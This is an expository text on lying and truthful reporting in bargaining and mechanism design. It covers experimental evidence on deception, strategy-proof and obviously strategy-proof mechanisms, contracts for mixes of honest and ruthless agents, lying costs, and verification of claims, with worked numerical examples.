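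*Communication, Learning, and Bargaining Breakdown* (Backus, Blake and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect of written messages on haggling on eBay's German site. Until May 23, 2016, buyers and sellers who haggled there could exchange only numbers. From that day, people using the website could attach a message of up to 250 characters to an offer, but buyers using the mobile app still couldn't. The study compared the two groups over the four weeks before and the four weeks after the change, using data on 3.3 million negotiations.

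About 44% of negotiations ended in a sale. Among people who used messages, being able to send them raised the chance of a sale by eight percentage points, cutting breakdowns by 14%. But only about 6% of negotiations on the website included a message, so the effect on the whole market was much smaller.

The benefit of messages grew over the first four weeks, apparently because sellers learned what to write. Regular sellers' messages became more alike, and messages that resembled those of experienced sellers were more likely to lead to a deal. Buyers' messages showed no such trend. Most buyers appeared in the data only once, so they had little chance to learn.

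These results show that talk helps people reach deals, but not whether people tell the truth, because nobody observed their real values. Justifying a price by pointing to costs seems to help, and excessive friendliness can backfire, but a ruthless seller would also learn which messages work.

Real bargainers don't generally beat the theoretical limit. In *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining*, Larsen estimated how much buyers and sellers valued used cars from about 265,000 negotiations in a wholesale market. The best possible result under Myerson and Satterthwaite's conditions was close to full efficiency in this market, but the actual bargaining fell short of that result. A designer therefore shouldn't assume that experienced traders will reach the 98% that McGinn and colleagues found in the laboratory.

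### How willing people are to lie

A bargainer may tell the truth out of conscience or because it has not thought of a profitable lie. Simpler experiments make the lie and its benefits obvious.

In 2005 Uri Gneezy published an experiment in which a sender knew how much two options would pay each player and a receiver had to choose between them without knowing. One option was better for the sender and the other for the receiver. The sender had to tell the receiver that one option would earn the receiver more, and 78% of receivers followed this advice. In a control experiment, other subjects chose between the same two options themselves. Their choice took effect 80% of the time, so they had about the same chance as a sender of getting the option they wanted, but they didn't have to lie.

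| Sender's gain from a successful lie | Receiver's loss | Senders who lied | Control subjects who chose the selfish option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 | $1 | 36% | 66% |
| $1 | $10 | 17% | 42% |
| $10 | $10 | 52% | 90% |

Many people who would take the money would not lie to get it. People lied more when they stood to gain more, and less when the lie would hurt the receiver more.

It is less clear whether higher stakes turn honest people into liars. Sjaak Hurkens and Navin Kartik argued in 2009 that Gneezy's results also fit a simpler account, in which some people never lie and the rest lie whenever they prefer the outcome. The share of people who lied divided by the share who chose selfishly is 55%, 40% and 58% in the three cases, and these differences could be due to chance. If this account is right, raising the stakes makes more people want the selfish outcome but doesn't make those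 who refuse to lie start lying.

In another common experiment, people roll a die in private, report the number and receive more money for higher numbers. The experimenter can't tell who lied but can compare the average report with the average expected from honest reports. A 2019 study by Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond combined data from 90 such experiments, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. On average, people gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. If each point on the die paid a dollar, honest reports would earn $3.50 on average and always reporting a six would earn $6, while the average participant would collect about $4.10. Raising the maximum payoff from a few cents to $50 made little difference.

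Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond concluded from these data and new experiments that people want both to be honest and to appear honest. Someone who cares about appearances may avoid claiming a six even after deciding to lie, because claiming one looks suspicious.

An average like this poorly predicts how any one agent will behave, since it can come from many people who lie a little or a few who lie as much as possible. Also, unlike in negotiations, the money in the die experiments usually comes from the experimenter, and nobody expects the participants to exaggerate. The experiments suggest that strangers often report truthfully even when lying is safe, but a designer facing one unknown party still has to allow for the possibility that the party is ruthless.

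The form of a message also affects how much people lie. Lundquist, Ellingsen and colleagues (2009), in *The Aversion to Lying*, studied sellers who knew their own skill and could send a buyer a written message about it. Sellers were less willing to tell bigger lies or to back a lie with a stronger promise. They lied least when they could write freely instead of choosing from prepared statements. A designer who hopes for honesty might therefore ask for specific claims in the party's own words, though a ruthless agent could easily write false ones.

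Listeners may also misjudge how honest speakers are. *Truth and Trust in Communication* reports an experiment in which participants played an advice game like Gneezy's after the experimenter had created a cooperative or competitive atmosphere. The atmosphere didn't affect the advisors' behavior, but decision makers trusted advisors less when it was competitive.

Speakers can also disclose a lot without any aversion to lying. Hongbin Cai and Joseph Wang found in 2006 that senders in experiments based on Crawford and Sobel's model reveal more than they would in any equilibrium. Suppose Sally, whose bias is 0.05, expects Rayco to take her at her word, so she lies by adding 0.05 to her true ability. If Rayco guesses this, it subtracts 0.05 and learns her ability exactly, while in the best equilibrium it learns only which of three ranges her ability falls in. Rayco learns the truth because it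 thinks one step further than Sally, so an agent that thinks further ahead than its listener won't disclose its values by accident in this way.

### Misreporting when the truth is best

Strategy-proof rules are supposed to make all this irrelevant, but people often misreport their values under them.

The second-price auction is VCG for a single item, so bidders do best by bidding their true value. In experiments that John Kagel and Dan Levin published in 1993, about 62% of bids were above the bidder's value and only about 30% were essentially equal to it.

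Overbidding is hard to unlearn because it rarely costs anything. Suppose a bidder values an item at $80 and bids $90, and the highest rival bid is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. The extra $10 matters only if that rival bid is between $80 and $90, which happens 10% of the time and then costs the bidder $5 on average. The mistake costs an average of 50 cents per auction, while an honest bidder makes an average profit of $32.

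*Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining* reports that bargainers, by contrast, persistently shaded their bids even when honest bidding was strictly the best strategy, as it is under the bonus procedure. It suggests that people may have an innate bias toward strategic misrepresentation, even where this harms both them and the group.

People make similar mistakes when much more is at stake. Many school systems and job markets use deferred acceptance, a procedure in which applicants submit a ranking and a computer applies for them, in order, to the places they ranked. Each school or employer provisionally holds the best applicants so far and rejects the rest, who move on to the next place on their lists. Applicants can't gain by submitting a false ranking.

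In a laboratory experiment that Yan Chen and Tayfun Sönmez published in 2006, 72% of participants ranked schools truthfully under deferred acceptance in one of the two settings. Only 14% did so under a rule that made each step's assignments final, which hurt people who ranked a popular school first and missed out. Strategy-proofness therefore made a large difference, but more than a quarter of participants still misreported under deferred acceptance.

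Researchers usually can't tell whether real applicants' rankings are honest, but some misreports were clear in a match for graduate psychology programs in Israel, where applicants could rank the same program with and without a scholarship. Avinatan Hassidim, Assaf Romm and Ran Shorrer found that about 19% of applicants either ranked the version without the scholarship higher or ranked only that version. Few people would prefer less money, so these applicants probably thought that asking for less would improve their chances of admission.

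Alex Rees-Jones and Samuel Skowronek tested 1,714 American medical students just after they took part in the national match for hospital jobs, which uses a version of deferred acceptance. In a similar task with money at stake, 23% submitted a false ranking.

Hassidim, Romm, Shorrer and Déborah Marciano found in a 2017 review that people make such mistakes more often if they have lower cognitive ability or expect stronger competition. A ruthless agent will report truthfully if it understands the rule, but a well-meaning agent may misreport because it is confused. The rule then makes the best decision for the reported values, which may be a poor one for the true values.

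### Making the best report obvious

Shengwu Li suggested in 2017 that people make these mistakes because they have to compare reports separately for each thing the others might do. He defined a stricter kind of dominance that avoids this. A strategy is obviously dominant if, for every alternative, its worst possible result is at least as good as the alternative's best possible result, starting from the first point where the two would lead a party to act differently. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if truthful behavior is obviously dominant for every party.

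The second-price auction is not obviously strategy-proof, because the worst result of bidding truthfully can be worse than the best result of another bid. For a bidder with a value of $80, the worst result of bidding $80 is to lose and gain nothing, while the best result of bidding $90 is to get the item for free and gain $80. To see why $80 is still the better bid, the bidder has to compare the two bids against each possible set of rival bids.

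An ascending auction passes the test. The price rises steadily, bidders drop out when they like, and the last one left pays the price at which the final rival dropped out. When the price is $60, a bidder who values the item at $80 can gain nothing by quitting and can't lose anything by staying until $80. Past $80, the bidder can't gain by staying and loses nothing by quitting, so the bidder never has to think about what the others will do.

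Li compared the two auctions in an experiment with groups of four. In the first five rounds, the second-highest bid in the sealed auction differed from the second-highest value by about $8 on average. In the ascending auction the difference was about $3. In the last five rounds the differences were about $5 and $2. Practice helped, but people were more accurate in the first rounds of the ascending auction than in the last rounds of the sealed auction.

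He found a larger effect when participants divided prizes in order of priority. In one version, everyone submitted a ranking and a computer gave each person their highest-ranked remaining prize when their turn came. In the other, participants took turns picking a prize. Only the second version is obviously strategy-proof, although honest behavior leads to the same outcome in both. The outcome differed from the honest one in 36% of the games with rankings and in 7% of the games with turns.

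Other experiments suggest that people cope better when they don't have to plan for every case in advance. *Learning from unrealized versus realized prices* cites evidence that traders find it easier to interpret a price they can see than to decide beforehand what they would do at each possible price.

A later test casts doubt on Li's explanation for the auctions. In a study published in 2022, Yves Breitmoser and Sebastian Schweighofer-Kodritsch repeated his experiment and added three intermediate formats. People bid more accurately when they submitted sealed bids and then watched a rising price determine the winner. Accuracy improved again when bidders in an ascending auction could see their rivals drop out. But letting people bid during the ascent instead of in advance, which is what makes the best strategy obvious in Li's theory, made no significant difference. The ascending auction does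 work better, perhaps because people can see how it works or learn from one another.

Obvious strategy-proofness also rules out many useful mechanisms. Itai Ashlagi and Yannai Gonczarowski proved in 2018 that, in general, no obviously strategy-proof mechanism can produce the same matches as deferred acceptance. A posted price for a buyer and a seller passes Li's test for obvious strategy-proofness, because each trader knows exactly what they would get by accepting if the other also accepts. The bonus procedure fails the test, because a buyer who shades their bid might still get the object for free, while one who bids honestly might not get it at all.

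Where no obvious mechanism exists, a designer can try to explain the existing one better. Asking directly for values may help a little. Possajennikov and Saran asked traders in a double auction to report their value or cost instead of naming a bid or ask. Some traders told the truth more often, although the auction rule was the same and still rewarded shading. Efficiency didn't change significantly.

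In a 2024 study of deferred acceptance, Gonczarowski, Ori Heffetz, Guy Ishai and Clayton Thomas found that many participants who were given a detailed explanation of the procedure could learn to calculate its outcomes without realizing that honesty was the best policy. Participants understood the case for honesty better when they were given a "menu" description, in which the other reports determine which places they can get and their own ranking then gets them their favorite of those places. Average behavior changed little, but participants who understood this case well reported truthfully at very high rates.

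## Designing for a mix of honest and ruthless agents

An honest agent doesn't need an information rent to tell the truth, so a designer who treats everyone as ruthless pays honest agents more than necessary. Experiments show that some people do tell the truth without such a rent. The designer can't identify them just by asking, but honest and ruthless agents may choose differently from the same set of offers, because only a ruthless agent can accept an offer that requires a lie. How much the designer can gain from this depends on what honest agents refuse to lie about.

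Suppose an employer hires a worker to produce an amount x, which is worth x to the employer and costs the worker θx²/2. θ is 1 if the job suits the worker and 2 if it doesn't. Both cases are equally likely, and only the worker learns θ. The worker is ruthless with probability g and can quit rather than work at a loss.

If the employer knew θ, it would order 1 unit from a suited worker for 1/2 and half a unit from an unsuited worker for 1/4. These payments just cover the worker's costs, and the employer's average profit is 3/8. But a suited worker who claims to be unsuited is paid 1/4 for half a unit that costs only 1/8 to produce, and so gains 1/8.

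The employer can prevent this lie by treating everyone as ruthless. Say it orders b units from workers who claim to be unsuited. A suited worker would gain b²/2 by making that claim, so the employer must pay suited workers a bonus of b²/2 for admitting the truth. The average profit is

½(b − b²) + ½(½ − b²/2),

which is largest at b = 1/3, where it equals 1/3.

The employer can instead treat everyone as honest and accept that some will lie. It then earns 3/8 from honest workers and 1/4 from ruthless ones, who always claim to be unsuited. If a share g of workers is ruthless, the average is 3/8 − g/8, which is more than 1/3 when g is less than 1/3.

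### Why the revelation principle fails

According to the revelation principle, some mechanism should give the same results as the contract that treats everyone as honest, but with every worker telling the truth. That mechanism would have to let ruthless workers admit they are ruthless and then order half a unit from them for 1/4, whether or not the job suits them. An honest worker who is willing to claim to be ruthless would also take that offer, because it yields a gain of 1/8 whenever the job suits them. Honest workers gain nothing under the original contract, so the mechanism doesn't give the same results.

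The proof of the revelation principle relies on a mediator who tells each agent's lies on its behalf. This makes no difference to a ruthless agent, but it lets an honest agent benefit from a lie it would have refused to tell. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont showed in 1986 that the principle can fail when what an agent knows limits what it can say.

A designer who faces some honest agents therefore can't consider only truthful mechanisms, because the best contract may be one under which ruthless agents lie, as the designer expects.

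### Honest about everything: passwords

Raymond Deneckere and Sergei Severinov assumed that honest agents reveal everything they know, including that they are honest. Their mechanisms use what they call passwords. Each agent reports its private information and lists all the reports it could have made. An honest worker can list only the true report, while a ruthless worker can list both the true and the false one.

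In the example, the employer pays the bonus only to suited workers who give the password by listing both reports. Suited honest workers produce 1 unit for 1/2 and gain nothing. Because fewer workers now receive the bonus, the employer can afford to order more from unsuited workers. The best order is 1/(2 + g), and the average profit is

1/4 + 1/(4(2 + g)).

If a third of workers are ruthless, the profit is 0.357, compared with 0.333 under either of the simple contracts.

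This separates the two kinds of worker completely, but it does so by paying people extra for showing that they can lie. It fails if an honest worker is willing to lie just once and claim to be ruthless.

### Honest only after a commitment

People who would lie to get a good contract may still honor it after signing. *Screening ethics when honest agents keep their word* (Alger and Renault, 2006) gives the example of plumbers and carpenters, who often learn what a job will cost only while doing it. Some of them will not inflate the bill if they have discussed the possibilities with the customer beforehand.

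In this model, workers know from the start whether they are honest, but they learn θ only after signing. An honest worker reports θ truthfully after signing, but will claim to be ruthless before signing if that gets better terms. The contract must contain exactly one message for each value of θ, which rules out passwords. Honest workers would see anything more elaborate as an attempt to manipulate them and would no longer feel bound to tell the truth.

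If the employer wants every worker to report θ truthfully, it can't do better than to treat everyone as ruthless. An honest worker who signs a contract meant for ruthless workers can collect any bonus in it. To pay honest workers less, the employer has to offer ruthless workers a contract under which they lie.

Alger and Renault found a way to do this that reverses the labels in one of two contracts. In the example, if a third of workers are ruthless, the best menu is:

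| | Worker says the job suits them | Worker says it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard contract, meant for honest workers | 1 unit for 0.531 | 0.4 units for 0.16 |
| Reversed contract, meant for ruthless workers | 0.25 units for 0.0625 | 1 unit for 0.58 |

A ruthless worker who signs the reversed contract lies every time. If the job suits them, they say it doesn't, produce 1 unit at a cost of 0.5, and gain 0.08. If the job doesn't suit them, they say it does and break even. The employer expects these lies, so it still learns θ.

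An honest worker who signed the reversed contract would have to tell the truth. If the job suited them, they would produce 0.25 units and gain 0.031. If it didn't, they would quit, because they would have to produce 1 unit, which would cost them 1 and pay only 0.58. They do just as well under the standard contract, where they gain 0.031 if the job suits them and break even if it doesn't. A ruthless worker has no reason to switch either, because one who is suited to the job can also gain 0.08 under the standard contract by claiming to be unsuited.

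To derive this menu, let h be the order from unsuited honest workers and r the order from unsuited ruthless workers. The employer pays these workers their costs, h² and r². A suited ruthless worker could sign the standard contract, claim to be unsuited and gain h²/2, so the reversed contract must offer them a bonus of h²/2. A suited honest worker could sign the reversed contract, tell the truth and gain r²/2, so the standard contract must offer them a bonus of r²/2. The employer's average profit is therefore

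g[½(r − r²) + ½(½ − h²/2)] + (1 − g)[½(h − h²) + ½(½ − r²/2)].

It is largest at

r = g/(1 + g) and h = (1 − g)/(2 − g),

where it equals

1/4 + g²/(4(1 + g)) + (1 − g)²/(4(2 − g)).

If few workers are ruthless, a small r costs the employer little and lowers the bonus for the many honest workers.

The menu works only if r is smaller than h, which requires g to be below 1/2. Otherwise, a suited ruthless worker would gain at least as much from the reversed contract by telling the truth. If g is very small, treating everyone as honest earns more than the menu. The two earn the same when 1 − 4g + g² = 0, or g = 2 − √3, which is about 0.27. So the menu is the best contract when between about 27% and 50% of workers are ruthless.

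Alger and Renault's general formulas give the same two orders and the same upper limit of 1/2. The lower limit depends on how often the job suits the worker. In the example, if the job suits at least two thirds of workers, the menu is best whenever fewer than half are ruthless. With other cost functions, the menu may never be best, and treating everyone as honest can be best even if most workers are ruthless.

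The menu raises the employer's earnings by just over 1% at most, from 0.3333 to 0.3375, when a third of workers are ruthless. Alger and Renault call the reversed contract "a bit unsettling" and doubt that honest workers would feel bound by a promise to produce more when the job doesn't suit them. An employer who thought an honest worker might have signed the reversed contract would also want to renegotiate it.

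Treating honest and ruthless agents differently is worthwhile more often in some other settings. In 2003 Alger and Ma studied an insurer whose physicians might collude with patients to submit false claims. They found that the insurer should offer honest and ruthless physicians different terms whenever honesty is likely enough, even though the ruthless ones still submit false claims.

### Honest only under fair treatment

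In a companion paper, Alger and Renault assumed that honest agents also care whether others lie. In that model, an honest worker tells the truth only if they think a ruthless worker is sufficiently unlikely to lie.

Suppose first that honest workers never misstate θ and don't mind what others do. The employer can then separate unsuited workers from suited workers who lie, without a password, by offering everyone who claims to be unsuited a choice of two orders. If a third of workers are ruthless, the small order is 0.43 units for a payment of 0.18, and the large order is 1 unit for 0.59. Unsuited workers take the small order, because producing 1 unit would cost them 1, more than the 0.59 they would be paid. Only suited workers who are willing to lie take the large order. Suited honest workers say that the job suits them and produce 1 unit for 0.5. The employer earns 0.357, the same as with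 passwords.

But honest workers can see that only liars would choose the large order. If they are even slightly intolerant of other people's lies, they won't be honest under this contract, so the employer can't separate the two groups completely. When θ has only two possible values, the employer can't separate them at all. It has to choose between the two simple contracts, and it can treat everyone as honest only if honest workers tolerate the lies that result.

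With three or more possible values of θ, the employer may again be able to separate some workers. If the middle value is close enough to the best one, the employer can do better than treat everyone as ruthless, even when honest workers are very rare.

### Who gains from other people's honesty

Under the commitment model, the gains in the example depend on the share of ruthless workers as follows:

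| Share of ruthless workers | Best contract | Employer's profit | Honest worker's average gain | Ruthless worker's average gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% or more | treat everyone as ruthless | 0.333 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| 33% | menu | 0.338 | 0.016 | 0.040 |
| 20% | treat everyone as honest | 0.350 | 0 | 0.063 |

Alger and Renault found that the same pattern holds generally. Once honest workers are common enough for the employer to change the contract, their presence benefits the employer and the ruthless workers. Honest workers do best when the employer expects most workers to be ruthless.

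Severinov and Deneckere found in 2006 that ruthless buyers also profit from honest ones when a monopolist sells to both. Suppose an object costs the seller nothing, and half of all buyers value it at $10 and half at $30. If all buyers are ruthless, the seller charges $30 and earns an average of $15 per buyer. If most buyers are honest, the seller does better by asking each buyer what the object is worth to them and charging that amount, with a minimum of $10. Ruthless buyers all say $10, so if they make up a share g of buyers, the seller earns an average of $20 − $10g per buyer, which is more than $15 when g is below 1/2. A ruthless buyer who values the object at $30 then gains $20, while honest buyers still gain nothing.

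A designer who cares about efficiency rather than profit also has a reason to exploit honest people. In the example with values and costs spread evenly from 0 to 1, trade creates an average gain of 1/6, but a rule that makes every worthwhile trade happen requires information rents of 1/3. If honest traders admit that they are honest and the designer leaves them no gain, only ruthless traders need rents. When at least half of the buyers and at least half of the sellers are honest, the rents are at most 1/6, so every worthwhile trade can take place without a subsidy.

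Saran (2011), in *Bilateral trading with naive traders*, proved that a mechanism must expropriate honest traders completely to be as efficient as the constraints allow. A mechanism that protects every trader from a loss therefore can't be the most efficient one.

Such a mechanism depends on honest people staying honest under a rule that rewards only ruthless agents. Alger and Renault's work on fairness gives a designer reason to doubt that they would.

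### Honest traders under a fixed rule

When the rule is fixed in advance, honest traders raise efficiency by making every worthwhile deal with each other. But ruthless traders may change their offers when they expect to meet honest partners, which can raise or lower efficiency.

Saran (2012) found in *How Naiveté improves efficiency in trading with preplay communication* that ruthless traders misrepresent their values less if the traders talk before they bid.

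Without talk, a trader who expects honest partners has more reason to shade. *(In)efficiency in private value bargaining with naive players* (Possajennikov and Saran, 2023) shows that this incentive can destroy an efficient equilibrium. Its main example, which Possajennikov and Saran also used to study face-to-face talk, has seller costs of 10 or 70 and buyer values of 30 or 90. In the efficient equilibrium, sellers with a cost of 10 and buyers with a value of 30 name a price of 30, and everyone else names 70.

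A buyer with a value of 30 gains nothing in this equilibrium, because the price is always 30. Now suppose a few sellers are honest and ask exactly their cost. If the buyer meets an honest seller who asks 10, a bid of 30 leads to a price of 20 and a gain of 10 for the buyer, while a bid of 10 leads to a price of 10 and a gain of 20. The lower bid rules out deals with ruthless sellers, but the buyer gained nothing from those. So the buyer bids 10 no matter how rare honest sellers are, and the pair misses a deal worth 20 whenever the low-cost seller is ruthless.

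The efficient equilibrium is less fragile if every trader gains something from it. When the costs are 5 and 70 and the values are 30 and 95, prices of 28 and 72 give buyers with a value of 30 and sellers with a cost of 70 a gain of 2 from their deals. An efficient equilibrium of this kind still exists if at most about 19% of traders are honest.

Possajennikov and Saran tested the prediction with 272 students. In half of the sessions, each trader had a 25% chance of facing a computer that always named its true value or cost. These honest computers raised the expected chance of a trade by about nine percentage points, although the theory suggested they might reduce efficiency. The increase came almost entirely from the computers making more deals. When a seller with a cost of 10 met a buyer with a value of 30, the two people's offers were compatible about 44% of the time in both kinds of session.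 Replacing a quarter of traders with honest computers raises the chance of a trade at that cost and value to 61%.

People also shaded their offers by about the same amount in both kinds of session. People hadn't found the efficient equilibrium, so the computers had no efficient behavior to disrupt. Traders mostly repeated their earlier offers and gradually adjusted them toward what would have worked in earlier rounds. The experiment therefore doesn't show that honest traders are harmless among agents who calculate their best response.

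Few of the students were consistently honest, either. When their value or cost was 30 or 70 in the main example, or the equivalent in the other one, they had little to gain from shading it, and they told the truth 28% of the time. When they had much more to gain, they told the truth only 7% of the time.

### When lying has a cost

So far, each agent has been either unable to tell a certain lie or completely willing to tell it. An agent may instead dislike lying and do it only if it gains enough from it.

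In 2009 Navin Kartik added such a penalty for lying to the basic model of cheap talk, in which Sally wants Rayco to give her a slightly more demanding job than her ability justifies. Suppose she can claim any ability from 0 to 1, and the penalty is the square of the difference between her claim and the truth. A slightly larger lie gets her a slightly more demanding job but also a larger penalty. With her bias of 0.05, the two effects balance when she exaggerates by about 0.05, except at the lowest abilities, where she exaggerates less.

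Rayco expects Sally to exaggerate and corrects for it, so over most of the range it learns her exact ability, not just whether it is low, middle or high. Sally gains nothing from the lie, but Rayco would underestimate her if she told the truth. Near the top of the range, applicants run out of higher numbers to claim, so the most able all make the highest claim and Rayco can't tell them apart.

Lying costs also help when an employer can't observe how hard someone works. *A Generalized Principal-Agent Model with Lying Costs* (Hafalir and Menzies, 2022) describes a worker who chooses high or low effort and then reports an effort level to the employer. High effort costs the worker y, and a false report costs them x. The project succeeds with probability 1 − q after high effort and q after low effort, where q is less than 1/2. The worker is risk-averse and values a wage at its square root.

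Suppose q is 1/4 and y is 6. The employer pays nothing to a worker who admits to low effort. To make high effort the best choice for a worker who claims it, the cheapest wages are:

| Cost of lying | Wage after success | Wage after failure | Average wage | Worker's net gain in utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 144 | 0 | 108 | 3 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 75 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 64 | 0 | 48 | 0 |
| 4 | 49 | 9 | 39 | 0 |
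| 6 or more | 36 | 36 | 36 | 0 |

If lying costs the worker at least as much as high effort does, a fixed wage is enough. The employer can ask whether the worker made the effort and rely on the answer. This holds even if the employer doesn't know each worker's exact cost of lying, as long as it knows that every worker's cost is at least 6. If some workers have lower costs, the employer's best contract may be one under which some of them lie.

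The employer has to tie pay to success for a worker who minds lying less. This exposes the worker to risk, so the worker wants a higher average wage. A worker whose lying cost is below 2 also gets an information rent. Workers therefore benefit from appearing dishonest when they negotiate the contract. Even a worker who would never lie gains 3 if the employer thinks their lying cost is zero.

But a worker can also appear too dishonest to be worth motivating. High effort raises the chance of success by 50 percentage points, so if success is worth 100 to the employer, it adds 50 to average revenue. That covers the average wage of a worker whose lying cost is 2, but not of one whose lying cost is 0.

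Hafalir and Menzies also consider what happens if performance pay makes people more willing to lie because they take it as a sign that the employer doesn't trust them. The employer then has to raise the bonus, because with a smaller one workers would claim high effort without making it. They assume this effect rather than demonstrate it, but the possibility is a reason to be careful about applying rules built for ruthless agents to people who are mostly honest.

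### A slight preference for the truth

A preference for honesty can remove bad equilibria even if it is too weak to stop any profitable lie. Suppose Jack, Jill and Tom all prefer blue paint to green, and they all know this. Each reports which color the group prefers, and the majority's answer wins. All three saying green is an equilibrium, because none of them can change the result alone.

Now suppose each agent would rather tell the truth when a lie gains them nothing. If all three say green, any one of them would switch to blue. If two say green, either can switch and get the color they prefer. The only remaining equilibrium is for everyone to tell the truth.

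Suppose at least three parties know each other's preferences, and the target rule picks an option whenever all of them, or all but one, like it best. In 2012 Bhaskar Dutta and Arunava Sen showed that if at least one party slightly prefers to tell the truth, some mechanism produces the target outcome in every equilibrium, and the designer doesn't need to know which party it is. Hitoshi Matsushima had already shown in 2008 that a slight preference for honesty widens the set of rules a designer can implement.

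These results help most with groups such as housemates or close colleagues, where the members know each other's preferences but the designer doesn't. A slight preference for truth won't stop a buyer from understating a value that only the buyer knows, because the lie is profitable.

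## Checking claims and penalising lies

A lie stops being profitable if an inspector catches it often enough and the liar then loses enough. Take the liar who gets 99% of a pie by claiming that anything less is worse than no deal, when telling the truth would get 50%. If an inspector catches a share p of such lies, and a caught liar loses the deal but faces no other penalty, lying gets 99(1 − p)% of the pie on average. The inspector must catch at least 49/99 of the lies, or about 49.5%, to bring that down to 50%.

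A penalty reduces the share of lies the inspector has to catch. If a caught liar must also pay 200, the required share falls to 49/299, or 16.4%. In general, if a lie yields L, the truth yields T and the penalty is F, the inspector must catch at least (L − T)/(L + F) of lies.

If inspectors also wrongly convict 5% of honest parties, honesty yields only 0.95 × 50 − 0.05 × 200 = 37.5. This makes lying more tempting by comparison, so the required share rises to 20.6%.

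| Penalty | Wrongful convictions | Average result of honesty | Share of lies to catch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | none | 50 | 49.5% |
| 200 | none | 50 | 16.4% |
| 200 | 5% | 37.5 | 20.6% |
| 950 | 5% | 0 | 9.4% |

The last row shows that if the penalty is above 950, an honest party would rather walk away than risk a wrongful conviction. Inspecting only a random sample of reports reduces this risk. Suppose an inspection catches 80% of lies and convicts 5% of the honest parties inspected. With a penalty of 200, inspecting 22% of reports is enough to deter lying, and an honest party then gets about 47.

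A liar also can't pay more than it has. If it can pay only 40, the inspector must catch 35% of lies to deter lying. A deposit ensures payment only up to the amount the party can put down. Large penalties encourage bribery, since a liar who stands to lose 299 would pay an inspector almost that much to keep quiet.

If fines can be large, a mechanism needs very few checks. *Probabilistic Verification for Obviously Strategyproof Mechanisms* (2018) proves that if the parties' possible values are bounded, fines and random checks can make any decision rule obviously strategy-proof. The average number of parties checked stays below a fixed limit no matter how many take part.

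All this requires a fact that someone can check. An inspector can examine a seller's invoices or a buyer's rival offer, but not how much Jill would enjoy a painted room.

### Proving a fact voluntarily

Sometimes a party can prove its own claim. Suppose Sally's ability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, she has a certificate that shows it exactly, and Rayco pays her its estimate of her ability. She can withhold the certificate but can't forge one.

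If applicants who showed nothing earned the average of 0.5, everyone with an ability above 0.5 would show their certificate. The average ability of the silent applicants would then be 0.25, so everyone above 0.25 would show theirs too. This continues until only an applicant with an ability of 0 has no reason to show a certificate. Economists call this unraveling. Sanford Grossman described it in 1981, and so did Milgrom (1981) in *Good News and Bad News*. In Milgrom's sales example, buyers assume that any product information a salesman withholds is unfavorable.

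Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024), in *From Design to Disclosure*, list several things that can stop unraveling. One is doubt about whether the party has any evidence. If half of all applicants have no certificate, Rayco can't assume the worst about a silent one. It pays silent applicants 0.41, so applicants whose certificates show less than that hide them. Even if only 10% have no certificate, those whose certificates show less than 0.24 stay silent. Unraveling can also stop because disclosure is costly. If showing a certificate costs 0.1, applicants below 0.2 don't show theirs. A third obstacle is that some listeners don't realize silence is suspicious.

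A more basic obstacle in price negotiation is that a buyer gains nothing by proving exactly what an object is worth to them. Suppose a buyer's value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100 and the object costs the seller nothing. Without evidence of the buyer's value, the seller charges $50 and earns $25 on average, while the buyer gains $12.50 on average. If the buyer proves that the object is worth $80 to them, the seller charges $80 instead.

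Even vague proof can help both sides. Suppose buyers can prove that their value is below some number, perhaps by showing a rival's offer. Those with values between $25 and $50 prove only that theirs is below $50, those between $12.50 and $25 prove that theirs is below $25, and so on. Buyers with values above $50 say nothing. The seller's best price for each group is the lowest value in it, so everyone buys. The seller's average profit rises to $33.33 and the buyer's average gain to $16.67. This wouldn't work without proof, because a buyer with a value of $80 would also claim a value below $50.

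But there is also an equilibrium in which the seller takes silence to mean a value of $100 and "below $50" to mean $50. Buyers then pay their full value whatever they prove. Ali and colleagues show that, in a broad class of such problems, disclosure can lead to almost any pair of average payoffs that the informed party could have produced by committing to a disclosure policy in advance. Being able to prove things can therefore leave a party better or worse off. Ali and colleagues note that worries about pressure to disclose led the US Congress in 2008 to bar health insurers from basing contracts on genetic test results. A designer can similarly protect the parties by forbidding the use of certain evidence.

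### When some lies are impossible

Evidence may rule out some lies but not others. A buyer can hide money but can't show money it doesn't have. *Verifiably Truthful Mechanisms* (2014) calls this partial verification and gives the example of workers who can pretend to be slower than they are, but not faster.

Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, worked out when a designer can still consider only truthful mechanisms without losing anything. Suppose grant applicants are of grade A, B or C, and each can pass for at most one grade above their own. A foundation wants to fund the A and B applicants. If it funds everyone who passes for a B, the C applicants will get in. So it should fund only those who pass for an A, which B applicants must lie to do and C applicants can't do at all.

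The revelation principle holds if, whenever a C applicant can pass for a B and a B can pass for an A, the C can also pass for an A. If B applicants do best under some rule by claiming to be As, the designer can instead give the result for an A to anyone who claims to be a B. This gives nobody a new reason to lie, because everyone who can pass for a B could already get that result by passing for an A. Hiding money satisfies the condition, since someone who can hide $10 and then another $10 can hide $20. The condition fails if applicants can exaggerate by at most one grade, because a C can then pass for a B but not for an A.

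### Deciding whom to check

If a check reveals the truth but costs money, the designer has to choose which claims to check. *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) solves this problem for a single prize and no payments. Everyone wants the prize, and each party alone knows how much good it would do with it. Examples include a government choosing a town for a hospital and a dean giving a job slot to one of several departments.

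The best rule names one party as the favorite in advance. If none of the others makes a claim above a threshold, the favorite gets the prize without a check. Otherwise, the designer checks the party whose claim is highest after subtracting the cost of checking it, and gives that party the prize if the claim is true.

Suppose Jack and Jill both want a grant from a foundation. Each would produce a benefit that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and a check costs 8. The foundation makes Jack the favorite. If Jill claims a benefit of r, giving Jack the grant without a check produces 50 on average. Checking the higher claim produces an average of 50 + r²/200 − 8. The two are equal at r = 40, so Jack gets the grant without a check if Jill claims less than 40.

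| Rule | Average benefit after checking costs |
| --- | --- |
| Always give Jack the grant, unchecked | 50 |
| Always check the higher claim | 58.7 |
| Favor Jack unless Jill claims more than 40 | 60.8 |

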